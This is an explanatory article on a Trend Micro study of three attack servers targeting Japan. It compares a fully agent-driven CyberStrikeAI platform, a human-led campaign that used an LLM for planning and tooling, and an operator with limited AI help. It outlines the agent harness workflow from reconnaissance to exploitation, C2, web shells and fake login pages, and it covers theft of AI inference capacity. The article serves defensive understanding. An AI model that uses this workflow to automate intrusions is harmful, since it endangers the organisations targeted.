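# Trend Micro's Comparison of Three AI-Involved Attack Infrastructures Targeting Japan

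## What Trend Micro published and the terms it uses

In October 2026 researchers at TrendAI, the enterprise security division of the Tokyo-listed company Trend Micro, published an analysis of three server environments that attackers had used to target organisations in Japan. The role of artificial intelligence (AI) differed in each. In one, AI agents handled the work from first examining a target to writing the report. In another, a person ran the operation and used a language model to plan it and build tools. The third belonged to an experienced human attacker, and the only traces of AI were in that attacker's tools and scripts. All three attackers looked for familiar weaknesses, such as outdated systems open to the internet and faulty settings.

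### The report and its occasion

Joseph C Chen and Bakuei Matsukawa wrote the report, and Trend Micro published it on 23 October 2026. The Japanese version is titled *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX"), and its subtitle translates roughly as "the reality of AI involvement, seen in three attack infrastructures targeting Japan". The English version is titled *Not Only ARTEX: The Different Levels AI is Used in Attacks Targeting Japan*. A short digest in Japanese is first in the list of research articles on TrendAI's *Deep Research* page.

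Trend Micro introduced TrendAI as a brand for business customers in April 2026, according to クラウド Watch's *「AIは攻撃者にも防御側にも強力な武器になる」* (2026), an interview with one of the company's executives. Trend Micro sells protection against the kind of attack that Chen and Matsukawa describe, and it advertised a webinar about the recent data leaks on the same web page as their report. Readers may want to allow for that commercial interest. Still, the report's message that AI use varies a great deal and the weaknesses are old ones is fairly sober for a security vendor.

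Trend Micro's comparison responds to a series of data leaks that Japanese companies and associations disclosed in the autumn of 2026. The information had leaked from their web systems, and many people blamed attackers who misuse AI. Chen and Matsukawa agreed that attackers were using AI against Japanese organisations, since they had seen it themselves, but they objected to treating all such use as the same.

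Despite the title, ARTEX is not one of the three cases. It is an AI system that carries out penetration tests (trial attacks that a system's owner has permitted) largely on its own. *サイバー攻撃AIツール「ARTEX」とは* (村田, 2026), published the same day as the TrendAI report, explained that a Chinese-speaking developer had released ARTEX for "study and research purposes". Four days earlier, the Japanese security company GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ had announced in *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026) that attackers were using the tool against firms in Japan. So ARTEX was already in the news, and Chen and Matsukawa used it as their point of reference.

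The three cases are easy to confuse with the published ARTEX attacks because one of the three attackers also used a freely available AI tool for penetration testing, though that tool was a different program, CyberStrikeAI. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the fullest English account of the report, says that TrendAI described its cases as distinct from the ARTEX attacks. The headlines of that article and TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) both lead with the 44 agents of a single case, so anyone who read only the headlines would think that TrendAI had found only full automation.

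### The stages of an intrusion

Breaking into an organisation's computers involves several different jobs, and AI can do some of them without touching the rest. Security researchers therefore tend to describe AI's part in an attack stage by stage. TrendAI had done so in July, in Trend Micro's *TrendAI™ Reports Nation-State Activity in H1 2026 APT Activity Roundup* (2026), where it found that states had used AI in more stages of an intrusion than in any earlier half-year it had tracked. The stages that matter for the October report are these:

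1. Reconnaissance. The attacker finds out what the target has connected to the internet: websites, login pages, equipment for remote access, and the software that runs on each.
2. Finding and validating a weakness. The weakness may be a flaw in a program, a wrong setting or a password that nobody changed after installation. A first search produces suspicions, many of them false, because a system can look outdated from the outside after its owner has repaired it. Validation means checking whether a suspected weakness can really be exploited.
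3. Exploitation. The attacker uses the weakness to run commands or read data without the owner's permission.
4. Persistence. The attacker arranges a way back in, so that a restart or a changed password does not end the intrusion.
5. Command and control, usually shortened to C2. This is the channel through which an attacker directs machines already broken into.
6. Data theft, or exfiltration. The attacker copies information out of the victim's network.

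Real intrusions do not always follow this order, and some skip a stage. An attacker who already has a working password does not need a software flaw to get in. One who can copy a customer database directly from a faulty website may not need persistence or C2.

TrendAI counted at least 19 identifiable organisations that the CyberStrikeAI operation had subjected to "validation activity", meaning that the attacker checked their weaknesses. Validation is distinct from exploitation, so the figure does not establish that any of these organisations were breached, though some may have been.

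### Models, agents and harnesses

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that can write prose, plans and program code. On its own it produces only text, so an attacker who asks it for a script still has to run the script, read the output and decide what to ask next, even if the model wrote all of the code.

An AI agent is a language model that has a goal and a set of tools, such as a network scanner, a web browser or a command line, and carries out steps itself, using each result to choose the next. For example, an agent checking whether a server has a known flaw can scan the server, identify its software, run a check suited to that software and try another if the first finds nothing. Because nobody has to direct each step, one operator can run many such tasks at once.

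The harness is the software around the agents that gives a model its tools, divides the work among agents and stores the results. The word had become common among programmers by the summer of 2026. DeveloperZine's *モデルの性能より「ハーネスの出来」で差がつく* (roughly, "The quality of the harness makes more difference than the performance of the model") describes a conference session held that July.

The harness also matters to anyone studying an attacker's server because its files are stored there. In many setups, the model runs on another company's computers and sends its answers over the internet. That may be why TrendAI could describe the CyberStrikeAI platform in detail, including the number of agents, while the models behind the attacks remain unknown.

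CyberStrikeAI, like ARTEX, is a penetration testing tool, which is software for attacking a system with its owner's permission. These tests find weaknesses so that the owner can fix them, but the software works the same way without permission. CyberStrikeAI is also open source, so anyone may download and change its code. Finding it on a server therefore proves little about the person who put it there. Evidence of an attack has to come from other material on the server, such as a list of organisations that never asked for a test, or data taken from them.

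### What an attack infrastructure is

Trend Micro uses the term 攻撃基盤, translated here as "attack infrastructure", for the whole server environment that an attacker used to run a series of attacks. The three environments it studied held tools and scripts for reconnaissance and attack, target lists, results, logs, and command histories.

These files are evidence of different things. A target list records whom the attacker meant to attack, whether or not an attack followed. A command history is a computer's record of the instructions typed into it, so it can show what the operator did by hand and in what order. Logs and results record what the tools did and what came back from the target. A script is a small program for a particular job, and the way it is written can suggest that a language model was involved.

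Outsiders do not normally see such files. The Hacker News describes the three environments as exposed, which usually means that outsiders could reach them over the internet. Attackers make this mistake surprisingly often. Trend Micro also found a badly configured C2 server that exposed attack data while it was tracking SHADOW-AETHER-040, its name for a campaign against governments and companies in Latin America that began in late 2025. Researchers learn a great deal from such servers, but only about careless attackers, so this kind of study misses operators who secure their servers well.

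The three environments also differed in how much engineering had gone into them. The least engineered resembled a skilled person's workbench, with most of the work done by hand. The most engineered was an agent platform that automated the whole process, including C2.

### The three labels

Chen and Matsukawa call their cases A, B and C and give each a label for the part that AI played.

Trend Micro calls Case A "AI-driven", which the heading in the Japanese report explains as an agent-type harness that takes on the entire process. An operator used CyberStrikeAI to divide an attack among 44 agents, from reconnaissance through to data theft and reporting. A human was therefore still involved, but the platform took over the work between the goal and the report.

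Case B is "AI-assisted", described in the heading as planning and toolmaking under human leadership. A person led the 24-day campaign, used a language model to plan and write tools faster, and stole land records, passwords and email data.

Trend Micro labels Case C "limited AI assistance" and explains that the way the tools were made shows traces of AI. An experienced operator targeted edge devices, the equipment between an internal network and the internet (VPN gateways, routers, load balancers), and used AI only to help write the tools and scripts.

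Cases A and B differ greatly because the platform runs the workflow in Case A and a person runs it in Case B. Cases B and C are much closer, since people led both operations and AI helped write tools in both. They differ in planning, where a model contributed in Case B but left no sign of having done so in Case C. This distinction depends on the evidence left behind as much as on what the attackers did. If the operator in Case C had planned the campaign with a chatbot on another computer, the server would hold no record of it and the case would have the same label.

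The labels also don't rank the cases by harm or the attackers by skill. Case B, in which a person was in charge, includes a confirmed data theft, while the best-known number from Case A concerns organisations whose weaknesses the platform was checking. TrendAI considered the operator in Case C, who relied on AI least, to be experienced, with settled habits for automating work and keeping evidence in order.

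The Hacker News blurs the differences between the cases by opening its article with the claim that AI was "a key element" of all three attacks. That is plainly right for Case A and defensible for Case B, but hard to reconcile with Case C, where the researchers used the word "limited".

### What the report covers and what it leaves open

Chen and Matsukawa studied material that three operators kept on their own servers. This is good evidence of how an operation worked, but weaker evidence of what happened inside each target. TrendAI opens its digest by asking how far attackers use AI against Japanese organisations. The three cases answer this only in part, because they show forms that such use takes but not how common each form is, or what share of the autumn's leaks involved AI.

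When they published, the researchers had found no evidence that the three cases share an operator. TECH+ reports that all three have the Chinese language in common, but that is weak evidence that the same people were behind them. The researchers also did not know which AI models the attackers used.

"Targeting Japan" is also a loose description, because it covers what the cases have in common but not everyone the attackers were after. The operator in Case A also went after organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. In Case C, the attacker searched for servers running WebLogic, Oracle's software for running business applications, and compiled lists that included organisations in Britain, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia.

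## The first server: CyberStrikeAI and its 44 agents

The operator in Case A used an existing free attack platform, CyberStrikeAI. It had been public for almost a year by October 2026, and at least one earlier attacker had run it. Its public documentation explains much of how such a platform works, but this operator may have used only some of the documented features or added others.

### Where CyberStrikeAI came from

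CyberStrikeAI's developer uses the name Ed1s0nZ on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, from the security company Team Cymru, dates the first code to 8 November 2025 and places the developer in China. Ed1s0nZ had also published PrivHunterAI and InfiltrateX, two tools that look for flaws that let users gain unauthorized privileges on a system.

CyberStrikeAI quickly drew interest on GitHub. By July 2026, about 5,000 users had bookmarked it and there were 813 copies of its code for others to modify, according to the software directory DEV.co. Many of these people are probably security professionals, students or just curious, and the figures don't show how many were attackers.

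Team Cymru believes the developer has "some ties to the Chinese government". In December 2025 Ed1s0nZ submitted CyberStrikeAI to a collection of security tools run by Knownsec, a Chinese company that reportedly works for the Ministry of State Security and the army. In January 2026 the developer's GitHub profile listed an award from China's national vulnerability database, which the ministry oversees, and the mention later disappeared. This is evidence that the developer had contact with government-linked organizations, but not that any of them commissioned the tool.

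### The campaign against FortiGate devices

FortiGate firewalls, made by the American company Fortinet, control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. In February 2026 Amazon's threat intelligence team reported that an unknown attacker had compromised more than 600 of them in 55 countries. The attacker had used commercial AI services, including DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, according to Briefly's *Open-Source CyberStrikeAI Deployed in AI-Driven FortiGate Attacks Across 55 Countries*. *AI‑Assisted FortiGate Breach* (Gunupuru, 2026) dates the campaign to January and February. A BleepingComputer article, reposted by the forum member Brownie2019 as *CyberStrikeAI tool adopted by hackers for AI-powered attacks*, put the number at more than 500 devices in five weeks.

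The security company NopalCyber attributes the FortiGate break-ins to management pages open to the internet and weak passwords with no second check, such as a code from a phone. The attacker did not exploit any flaw in FortiGate's software. The attacker took complete configuration files from the firewalls, then used stolen passwords to enter internal networks and target backup systems. NopalCyber considered this consistent with preparation for ransomware, since a victim without backups is more likely to pay.

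Will Thomas and his colleagues at Team Cymru made the connection to CyberStrikeAI through an internet address that Amazon had published as part of the attacker's infrastructure. In its own scanning records, Team Cymru found a program at that address whose banner, the line of text that some programs send to anyone who connects, identified it as CyberStrikeAI. Traffic records also showed the address communicating with FortiGate devices.

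This is good evidence that the attacker had CyberStrikeAI on a server used in the campaign, but weaker evidence of what the tool did there. Traffic records of this kind show which addresses communicated and when. They don't identify the program responsible, so another tool on the same server could have done some or all of the work.

Some news coverage missed that distinction. TechNadu's *CyberStrikeAI Deployed in Over 600 FortiGate Attacks Targeting 55 Countries* attributes all of the breaches to the tool and claims that the operation relied heavily on 21 addresses. Team Cymru saw CyberStrikeAI running on 21 addresses between 20 January and 26 February, but that count includes any use of the tool. Only one of the addresses had communicated with the breached firewalls, as SC Media's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks* correctly reports. Gunupuru describes all 21 servers as "attacker-controlled",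 but Team Cymru's data can't distinguish attackers from testers working with permission.

An earlier article in The Hacker News (2026) describes the FortiGate attacker as a suspected Russian speaker. If that is right, a tool by a Chinese-speaking developer had reached a Russian-speaking attacker within three months of its first release. So the use of CyberStrikeAI in Case A does little to identify the operator.

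### How the software connects a model to attack tools

Ed1s0nZ's README file, *CyberStrikeAI*, describes the software as an "AI-native security testing platform". The software is a harness in the sense explained earlier and does not include a language model. Before first use, an operator has to enter the address of a model service, an access key and a model name. The README gives GPT, Claude and DeepSeek as examples. CyberStrikeAI sends its requests in the format that OpenAI's service accepts. Many other providers accept the same format, so an operator can switch models by changing a few settings.

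This makes it a little surprising that TrendAI does not know which model the operator used, since the platform keeps the model's name in its configuration file. The researchers may not have had that file, or they may have had it but been unable to rely on it, because an operator can send requests through an intermediary that hides which model is answering.

The attack tools are more than 100 existing programs, most of which have nothing to do with AI. They include network scanners, programs that test websites for common flaws, password crackers and collections of ready-made exploits. Human testers have used many of them for years.

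CyberStrikeAI connects the model to the older programs through short text files, one for each program, called recipes in the README. A recipe describes what a program does and what information it needs. The model fills in the details, such as which server to scan, and CyberStrikeAI runs the program and returns the output to the model. The older programs therefore do most of the technical work, while the model uses the results to choose the next step.

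The operator can give instructions in ordinary language. According to the software site SourceForge, users can automate an attack from reconnaissance to reporting "without manual sequencing of tools". The platform also connects to the chat apps DingTalk and Lark, so an operator can direct it from a phone.

Much of the remaining software deals with the limits of language models. A scan can produce far more text than a model can usefully read at once, so the platform shortens long results and saves the full version in a file the model can open later. It also keeps shared notes for each project, which can include the targets and how to log in to them. Agents in later sessions receive these notes so they don't have to rediscover what earlier agents found.

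### The workflow from reconnaissance to report

TrendAI found that the operator in Case A had used CyberStrikeAI to turn an attack into a repeatable workflow. The Hacker News lists its stages in order, and the README shows what the standard software offers for most of them:

1. Reconnaissance. The agents can query search engines that index equipment connected to the internet, and can scan a target directly to see which systems answer and what software they run.
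2. Finding and validating weaknesses. Scanners produce a list of suspected flaws and the agents follow them up. The platform stores each one with a severity and a status, which can be open, confirmed, fixed or false positive.
3. Exploitation. For a weakness that looks real, the agents have access to exploit collections and password crackers.
4. Command and control. Machines that the attacker has broken into report back to the platform, which stores a queue of orders for each. Agents can issue these orders themselves.
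5. Persistence. The platform can manage web shells, small programs that an attacker leaves on a web server in order to run commands there later. The operator can type the commands or leave them to an AI assistant.
6. Data theft. The web shell manager includes a file browser that can download files from the victim's server.
7. Reporting. The platform stores every conversation and every use of a tool, draws a diagram of how the attack progressed, and exports the findings.

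The command and control part of CyberStrikeAI appears to be fairly new. The description that Team Cymru quoted in early 2026 does not mention it, but the README did by June. If Ed1s0nZ added it between those dates, the operator in Case A could run more of an attack within the platform than the FortiGate attacker could.

The list shows what the operator had set the platform up to do. An attack on a particular organisation may have stopped at any point, and most attacks probably stopped early.

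### What dividing the work among 44 agents means

The standard CyberStrikeAI software defines each specialised agent in a text file, with a short description and instructions for one kind of task. All 44 agents can use the same model on the same server, so they are more like job descriptions than individual hackers.

By default, a coordinating agent receives the goal, breaks it into tasks and gives each task to a specialised agent. If the goal is to check one company, the coordinator might first have a reconnaissance agent list the company's public systems. If the list includes an old login page, the coordinator can pass that page to an agent with instructions for testing websites, then use the result to decide whether to go further. The coordinator can do this without reading all the raw output, and the website agent needs no information about the rest of the company.

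Dividing the work like this is practical because language models tend to do better on a narrow task with relevant information than on a broad one with a lot of clutter. Separate instructions also let the operator improve one step without changing the others.

However, the number of agents is a poor measure of the platform's power or speed. One agent with a strong model could outperform 44 with a weak one, and the 44 agents do not necessarily work at the same time. For example, an operator can queue many jobs in CyberStrikeAI, and the platform runs them one at a time.

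For an attacker with a list of organisations, the queue may matter more than the number of agents. The operator can enter the list once and do something else while the platform applies the same procedure to each organisation. If the software crashes, it can resume from a saved point. The main benefit is that each target needs less of the operator's attention, which would otherwise limit how many targets one person could handle.

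### Japanese forms and fake login pages

The Hacker News and TECH+ both report that the platform in Case A could also generate input forms and fake login pages in Japanese. A fake login page imitates a real one to collect the passwords people type into it.

This function depends on the target's language, whereas scanning a server is much the same in any country. A login page in clumsy Japanese would make many employees suspicious. Current language models write fluent Japanese, so an attacker who does not know the language can now produce a convincing page, and a different one for each target.

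The README's list of main features in June did not include fake login pages. The operator may have added the function, or it may have come with a later version of the software. Either way, somebody configured this installation to produce Japanese text, which suggests that the focus on Japan was deliberate. The two articles do not show that the pages worked, since they do not say how many people received one or entered a password.

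### The 19 organisations and their reports

The activity was concentrated in a short period in October 2026. Trend Micro published its findings on 23 October, so this period cannot have been much longer than three weeks. In that time the operator carried out validation activity against at least 19 identifiable organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan.

Both figures are minimums. "Identifiable" implies that the researchers could tell which organisation a record referred to, and there may have been others they could not identify. The operator also targeted organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. These may account for the remaining three, but The Hacker News mentions them separately and does not say how many there were.

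Comparing these 19 organisations with the 600 firewalls in the FortiGate campaign doesn't show that Case A was a small operation. The 19 are organisations whose weaknesses an attacker had checked, while the 600 were devices that an attacker had compromised, several of which may have belonged to one organisation.

TrendAI argues from the files that the operator had automated the work. Each of the 19 organisations had a report in the same format and an index of evidence, and the researchers concluded that these were "outputs of a structured process run by the platform" rather than notes an operator had left. The number of organisations alone would not show automation, because a skilled person with ordinary scanning tools could check 19 in three weeks.

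Somebody checking 19 targets by hand will usually write a lot about the interesting ones and very little about the rest. They will also abbreviate, change their layout halfway through and forget to save some of the evidence. Software that stores every finding in the same fields can produce the same headings each time, even for a target where it found nothing interesting. It can also link each claim to the tool output behind it with almost no extra work, whereas few people would compile such an index 19 times for their own use.

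The uniform reports are strong evidence of automation but only weak evidence of AI. A disciplined person can fill in a template, and the operator in Case C also kept evidence in good order. Ordinary vulnerability scanners have produced uniform reports for decades without a language model. The main evidence for AI is the platform itself, whose agents cannot work without a language model. Together, the reports and the platform support the label "AI-driven" much better than either would alone.

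Even a tidy report can be wrong, because a language model may misread a scan and record a weakness as confirmed when it does not exist. Someone would have to compare the reports with the stored tool output, or with the targets' own systems, to find out whether and how often this happened. Until then, it is safest to read the 19 reports as evidence that the platform examined these organisations, not as proof that each had the weaknesses described.

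### How well the word "autonomous" fits

Trend Micro calls Case A "AI-driven", but The Hacker News summarises the three cases as "autonomous and AI-assisted attacks", and other writers call ARTEX and similar tools "autonomous". "Autonomous" can mean several things, and the evidence from this server supports some of those meanings much better than others.

In the narrowest sense, a system is autonomous if it chooses its own next step, as any AI agent does. The uniform reports suggest that the platform worked through its procedure this way for at least 19 organisations.

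A more demanding sense is that the system carries out an attack from start to finish without human intervention. The evidence doesn't show whether CyberStrikeAI did this. It has an approval mode that pauses before an agent uses a tool and waits for a person to agree. The operator can exempt chosen tools, so harmless scans might run freely while anything riskier needs permission. They can also require approval for dangerous commands to machines they have already broken into. The reports could look very similar whether the operator approved every exploit by hand or let them all run without approval.

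It is also unclear how many organisations the operator breached, if any. Validation can come close to a breach, because the surest way to confirm a weakness is to exploit it. For example, an agent may have to read some of a database to confirm that it is readable. Even so, the full sequence of stages may never have run against a real organisation.

Nothing in Case A supports the idea that the system was autonomous in the strongest sense, which would mean that it decided whom to attack. A person had to install the software, connect it to a model and give it a task. That person may have supplied the names of 19 organisations, or may have asked the platform to find Japanese organisations with a certain kind of weakness and let the agents select them. The second approach would have delegated more judgement to the agents, but a person would still have set the goal.

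Data on the server might answer some of this, because the platform saves its conversations. A complete copy could show what the operator typed and how long the agents worked between instructions. If most conversations began with a single request and ended with a report, that would be good evidence that the agents worked largely alone. Frequent corrections would suggest that the operator was guiding them, which would make Case A look more like Case B.

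## The second and third servers: people in charge, AI helping

People led the operations in Case B and Case C. Unusually, the attacker in Case B wanted AI computing capacity as well as data. Case C lasted much longer.

### A 24-day campaign and its files

The campaign in Case B lasted 24 days in August and September 2026. The operator used a language model to speed up planning and tool development, according to The Hacker News. A model in this role might turn a general aim into a list of steps, or write a small program that sorts scan results.

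The Hacker News attributes the findings on Case B to the "infrastructure and artifacts" without naming the files that showed what the model did. Of the kinds of file Trend Micro lists for the three servers, command histories and scripts give little evidence of who did the planning, since somebody following a model's plan types the same commands as somebody following their own. To conclude that a model had helped with planning, TrendAI probably needed a written plan, a saved conversation or notes meant for a model to read.

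Attackers often leave such files behind. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, has collected many from attackers' machines. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which let a model work directly on a user's files, save a record of what the user asked, which is fairly direct evidence of who did what. In one case, Talos had records of five sessions between a model and someone sending bulk email, with instructions as short as "u do it".

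In another case, Talos had the standing instructions that a French-speaking attacker had written for an AI assistant and a settings file with 121 kinds of command the assistant could run without asking, but no conversation between them. These files show how the attacker meant to use the AI, but not what it did.

An agent's notes can fill some of that gap. Trend Micro reported that in the SHADOW-AETHER-040 campaign in Latin America, the attacker kept a folder for each victim and told an AI agent to record its work there. The agent could later read the notes and resume an unfinished task. The same notes give investigators a running record of the attack.

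The campaign in Case B lasted 24 days, but nobody knows how long the same person would have needed alone, so it is unclear how much time the model saved. Some gain is plausible, because Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that attackers had become more productive in reconnaissance, deceiving people and developing malware by the end of 2025.

### The theft from a geographic information server

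In one Case B intrusion, the attacker broke into a geographic information system (GIS), which stores maps together with records about the places on them. The server was open to the internet and still had its default username and password. The attacker stole cadastral records, commercial records, Windows credentials and email data.

Cadastral records describe plots of land, including their boundaries and usually their owners. The Windows credentials may have been more useful to the attacker, because they can give access to other computers on the same network. Stolen email can reveal who deals with whom, which helps a fraudster write a believable message. It is unknown whether the attacker used any of the data in these ways.

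This theft did not require AI. Default passwords are often in the product's manual, and a person can try one in under a minute. A model may have helped find the server or write a tool to copy the data, but the person could have done both without it, so it would be misleading to say that AI stole the land records.

Attackers can also use AI after a break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that researchers at Gambit Security studied three unrelated attackers, some of whom used AI to work out which business information was valuable. TrendAI credits the model in Case B only with planning and tool development, so there is no particular reason to think it chose what to steal.

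Other attackers have also targeted map servers. *Countering AI with AI* (Joey Chen, 2026) describes an attack on a Vietnamese government server in which the attacker tried to exploit ArcGIS, a widely used GIS product. (Joey Chen works at Cisco Talos and is not the same person as TrendAI's Joseph C Chen.) The attacker, whom Talos calls UAT-10147, speaks Chinese, but a shared language and an interest in maps are not enough to link that operation to Case B. UAT-10147's files documented a lot of scanning but few confirmed break-ins, whereas TrendAI could identify what the attacker in Case B had taken.

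### Breaking in to get AI capacity

TrendAI also concluded that the campaign in Case B was designed to target AI workflow platforms and inference services, to get large amounts of inference capacity at low cost. Inference is the computing needed each time a trained model answers a request. It requires expensive chips, so most users pay an inference service to do it, usually according to how much text the model reads and writes. An AI workflow platform connects models to a company's data and other software, for example to sort incoming email, and often stores the access keys for all of them.

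An access key is like a password for software. Anyone who sends it with a request gets an answer, and the provider charges the owner of the key. An attacker can copy the key and use it from anywhere until the owner notices and cancels it. The attacker can also send requests through the victim's system, which either adds the key or runs a model on the victim's chips. That may be harder for a provider to detect, because the requests come from the usual place. Security companies often call both kinds of theft "LLMjacking".

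Attackers want this capacity for several reasons. An AI agent sends a request to a model at nearly every step, so a platform that works through a long list of targets can run up a large bill. Stolen access also helps hide the attacker, because a provider that notices the abuse will find the victim's account. A thief can also sell the access at a discount.

The words "large amounts" are a little odd, because the model only helped with plans and tools, and one person can get plenty of both from an ordinary subscription. The operator may have wanted to resell the capacity or run something more automated later, but both are guesses. It is also unclear how much capacity the operator obtained, if any.

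Other evidence from 2026 shows attacks similar to Case B. The security company GreyNoise set up a fake AI system, left it open to the internet and recorded 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. One campaign looked for badly configured proxies, servers that pass requests on to a model, and tested whether they gave access to models from OpenAI, Google and others. This is close to the aim in Case B, because an open proxy can give a stranger free use of a model that its owner pays for.

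Another campaign tried to make AI servers connect to a computer that the attackers controlled. eSecurity Planet's *AI Deployments Targeted in 91,000+ Attack Sessions* reports 1,688 such sessions within 48 hours around Christmas. The attackers checked their success with a testing service that legitimate researchers also use, so some of the visitors may have been looking for flaws to report. GreyNoise's figures come from decoys, so they show interest in AI servers but don't measure how much capacity attackers stole from real systems.

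In August, the month the Case B campaign began, Microsoft (2026) published an investigation of attacks on real systems running three pieces of AI software. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to different models, RAGFlow lets a model search an organisation's documents, and Kestra is a workflow platform. Microsoft argues that such systems attract attackers because they combine passwords, data, connections to models and permission to run programs. An attacker who breaks into one may therefore get AI capacity as well as passwords and data.

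In its summary of those findings, the security company Aviatrix says the attackers collected keys for model providers and mined cryptocurrency, an older way to profit from other people's computers. Aviatrix lists unauthorised use of AI services only as a possibility. It also dates the attacks to "between 2026 and early 2027", which cannot be right, so the summary's other details deserve some caution.

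A criminal's own figures need at least as much caution. Security Arsenal (2026) described NadMesh, a network of hijacked computers that appeared in July and searched for AI tools that developers had put online without protection. On its control panel, the operator claimed to have 3,811 different keys to Amazon's cloud service. Such keys can sometimes give access to AI models, but they can also give access to ordinary servers, so the number is not a count of stolen AI access.

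Attackers have many targets. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a TrendAI report, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues found that a significant number of AI servers were open to the internet, ran outdated software and lacked proper security controls. They also counted 2,130 newly disclosed AI-related vulnerabilities in 2025, about a third more than the year before.

There is good evidence that attackers look for AI systems and steal keys from them, but much weaker evidence of how much inference they then use. Case B is useful because the evidence of the attacker's aim comes from the attacker's own server. Someone who sees only the victim's side may find that a key was stolen but not be able to tell why.

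### Six campaigns against edge devices

TrendAI estimates that the operator in Case C ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026. The operator targeted edge devices from Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha, and also attacked WebLogic servers and exposed VPN devices, which let employees reach an internal network from outside. Cisco, Citrix and F5 sell their equipment worldwide, but many Japanese businesses use Yamaha routers, so a tool for attacking those would be useful mainly in Japan.

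The operator relied on published vulnerabilities, management functions, and credentials in configuration files. A published vulnerability is a publicly known flaw, often one the manufacturer has already released a fix for. Management functions are the features administrators use to control a device, and an attacker who can reach them may not need a flaw. A configuration file stores a device's settings, sometimes including passwords for other systems, which an attacker can use to get into those systems, as in the FortiGate campaign.

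The Hacker News describes these attacks as opportunistic, meaning the operator targeted devices because they were exposed. The operator's WebLogic lists fit that description, since they cover Britain, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia, which have little in common as targets. The lists do not prove that any break-ins occurred, and the figure of six counts operations rather than victims, so the number of victims could be much higher or quite low.

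The operator used AI only to develop tools and scripts, which is a very common use among attackers. Microsoft has observed that most malicious use of AI consists of producing text, code or media, including drafting scripts and finding errors in malware. MITRE's standard catalogue of attackers' methods has an entry for obtaining AI tools, which mentions writing basic scripts as one of their uses. The South Korean security company AhnLab also sees AI mainly as a complement to attackers' own abilities, though it adds that AI has recently begun to influence how some attacks unfold.

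### How investigators recognise AI's hand in a script

Neither The Hacker News nor TECH+ describes the traces of AI that TrendAI found in the Case C tools. Investigators can look for several kinds of traces, some of which are much stronger evidence of AI use than others.

A saved conversation that ends with the script is about the strongest evidence that AI wrote it. The next strongest is leftover text that makes sense only as part of a chatbot's answer, such as an offer to add more features, which a careless user has copied along with the code. Most other signs are stylistic. Models tend to explain lines that need no explanation, give every function the same layout and print neat progress messages, which people seldom bother to do when writing a quick script for their own use.

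Style is weak evidence that a model wrote the code. Models learned to program from human code, so a careful programmer can produce everything on that list without help. Code from a model may also look entirely human, because an attacker can ask for short code with no comments or delete the comments afterwards.

Attackers also download a lot of code that other people have published, some of it written with AI. An attacker's server can therefore contain a script written by a language model even if the attacker has never used one. To conclude that the attacker used AI, an investigator needs some sign that the script was made for this operation, such as the names of the attacker's own folders or targets.

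In the French-speaking attacker's code, Cisco Talos found mislabeled vulnerabilities, repeated sections and features that did not work as described. Language models make errors like these, but so do inexperienced programmers. Talos already knew from the instruction files that AI had helped. Without those files, it would have been hard to tell whether the errors came from a model or from a person in a hurry.

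Joey Chen's study of UAT-10147 gives some idea of how often investigators can reach a firm view. Chen found strong indications of AI help in 209 of the 6,360 files on the attacker's exposed server, or about 3%. The signs in the rest were mixed or inconclusive, or pointed only to possible AI help.

The 3% figure doesn't measure how much of the attacker's work AI did, because the server also held target lists, password lists, logs and public exploit code, most of which nobody would ask a model to write. The figure is more useful as a warning about the method. Even with the whole server to study, Chen could confidently judge only a small part of it, and nobody but the attacker knows whether the 209 are right.

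Chen used language models to help with the analysis. They were good at summarising scripts and matching each one to the logs it had produced. Their conclusions about authorship needed much more human checking, because these were more likely to go beyond the evidence.

Important claims still rest on traces like these. In May 2026 Google's threat intelligence group announced the first case it had found of an attacker using AI to develop a working exploit for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. It cited traces in the attack code as evidence of AI use, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Threat Tracking Report*. Google also ruled out Mythos, a model from Anthropic. Style alone is rarely enough to rule out a particular model, so Google may have had other information.

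Jia, writing for the security company ReliaQuest, advises defenders to watch what attackers do rather than look for one obvious "AI tell". This is sensible for a company under attack, which has to stop a malicious script no matter who wrote it. TrendAI did have to consider authorship, but it had a whole server to examine. A sudden change in the style of one person's scripts, for example, is better evidence of authorship than the style of any single script.

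Even reliable signs of AI would not show how much of a script a model had written. The model may have written the whole script from a one-line request, or only corrected an error in code the operator wrote years ago. "Limited" in the label for Case C therefore describes the kind of work in which the traces appear. The label would still fit if a model had written most of the operator's code.

### Why TrendAI considered the operator experienced

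TrendAI based this judgement on the operator's "established practices for automation and evidence management". Beginners tend to lose track of which systems they have already tried and where they saved the results. Six campaigns over ten months also gave the researchers more chance to see the operator's habits than a single break-in would have.

An attacker's habits are probably a better guide to their experience than the quality of their code, because a model can now write clean code for a beginner. Cisco Talos therefore judges skills separately. It rated the French-speaking attacker as a novice-to-intermediate programmer but an intermediate operator, who could assemble a large list of targets and run scanners at high speed with flawed tools. The bulk emailer knew a great deal about email and left most of the programming to AI.

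Tidy files are not conclusive either, because software can produce them, as CyberStrikeAI did in Case A. In Case C, however, TrendAI found signs of AI only in the tools and scripts, and the word "established" suggests that the researchers saw the same habits more than once. Their judgement seems reasonable, though it describes how the person worked and does not measure skill.

Experience may also have helped the attackers get a lot out of limited AI use. Talos found that what attackers can achieve with a model depends largely on the skill they already have. Someone who has attacked routers for years can ask for the exact script they need and will notice when it is wrong, while a beginner may accept a script that only looks right.

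### Help that leaves no trace

The traces on a server show only the minimum amount of help AI gave, since a conversation with a chatbot on another computer leaves none there. Some help produces no file at all, because the attacker only has to read the answer. A model can translate a Japanese login page, explain an error message or summarise the manual for an unfamiliar router. This applies to both Case B and Case C. Even the minimum could be too high if a script that looks like a model's work was written by a person.

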